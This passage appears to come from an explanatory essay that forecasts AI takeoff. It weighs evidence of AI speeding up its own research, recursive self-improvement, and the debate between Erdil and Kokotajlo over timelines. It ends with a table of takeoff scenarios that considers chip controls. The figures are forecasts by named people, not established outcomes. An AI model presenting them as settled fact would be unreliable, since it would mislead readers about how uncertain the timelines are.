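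On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave the *Financial Times* a more optimistic account. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called AI's help in improving AI a major factor in the quality of recent models and the speed of their release. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, so he may have been describing progress made after the October report. But a company can release models more often without improving them faster, and he didn't say AI could do the work without people. METR's figure is better evidence because it measures the models' abilities, but it covers only one company.

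### Would the acceleration continue?

Even a lasting doubling in the speed of research on learning wouldn't produce an efficient learner immediately. In December 2025, Patel thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Doubling the speed of that research would shorten this to two and a half to five years, and making it ten times as fast would shorten it to six to twelve months.

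A tenfold acceleration is possible if progress compounds through recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up research and the faster research produces even better AI. If the first large improvement takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of them will fit into two years. But if new ideas get harder to find as fast as the researchers get better, each improvement will still take a year, and ten will take a decade.

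Cotra says that if the recent acceleration simply continued, superintelligence would arrive within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that on a naive extrapolation full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, and that METR saw no clear bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. But METR observed only about a year of faster progress, which is too little to show that the acceleration would continue through much larger improvements.

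This is the main disagreement between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Patel hosted their discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil puts the chance of an explosive acceleration in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent. It would require a feedback loop in which AI keeps finding more efficient ways to use a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data, through many orders of magnitude. He doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to make this likely. His median date for full automation is 2040.

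Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects current weaknesses such as data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly", leaving AI that learns fast from all sorts of experience. He made a similar argument in 2025, when he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people by the end of 2028, while Patel gave even odds for 2032.

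Kokotajlo therefore treats poor sample efficiency as a problem that automated researchers would solve early. Erdil's doubts apply to that step too. If finding an efficient learner takes many large experiments, compute will limit how soon anyone succeeds, however many automated researchers there are. But compute will hardly matter if all it takes is one clever idea that people can test on a small model. Nobody knows which is true, so the current size of the learning gap is a poor guide to how long it will last.

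Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop. This would show human-level learning across very different games if the AI needed about as much practice as a person, but only human-level performance if it needed years of simulated play for each game.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that their probabilities aren't far apart and that even the lower one is high enough to require a serious plan. Superintelligent researchers would still have to wait for patients to recover and crops to grow, so Patel's forecast for 2030 is more plausible in fields where results come quickly or good records already exist.

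The table shows what each combination of learning speed and research automation would mean for takeoff.

| How a human-level AI learns | Who does most AI research | What this implies for takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | People | AI spreads quickly to new jobs, most slowly where results take months or years. Takeoff could take under two years if training is as cheap as Byrnes expects, and controls on chips would then do little. |
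| Fast | AI | This is probably the shortest takeoff, perhaps months. Experiments and slow results in the outside world set the main limits. |
| Slow | People | AI takes over jobs one by one, starting where data is plentiful. Takeoff probably lasts many years, and controls on chips have the most effect. |
| Slow | AI | AI first pulls far ahead in programming, mathematics and AI research. Takeoff becomes short if it discovers an efficient way to learn, and otherwise remains uneven. |
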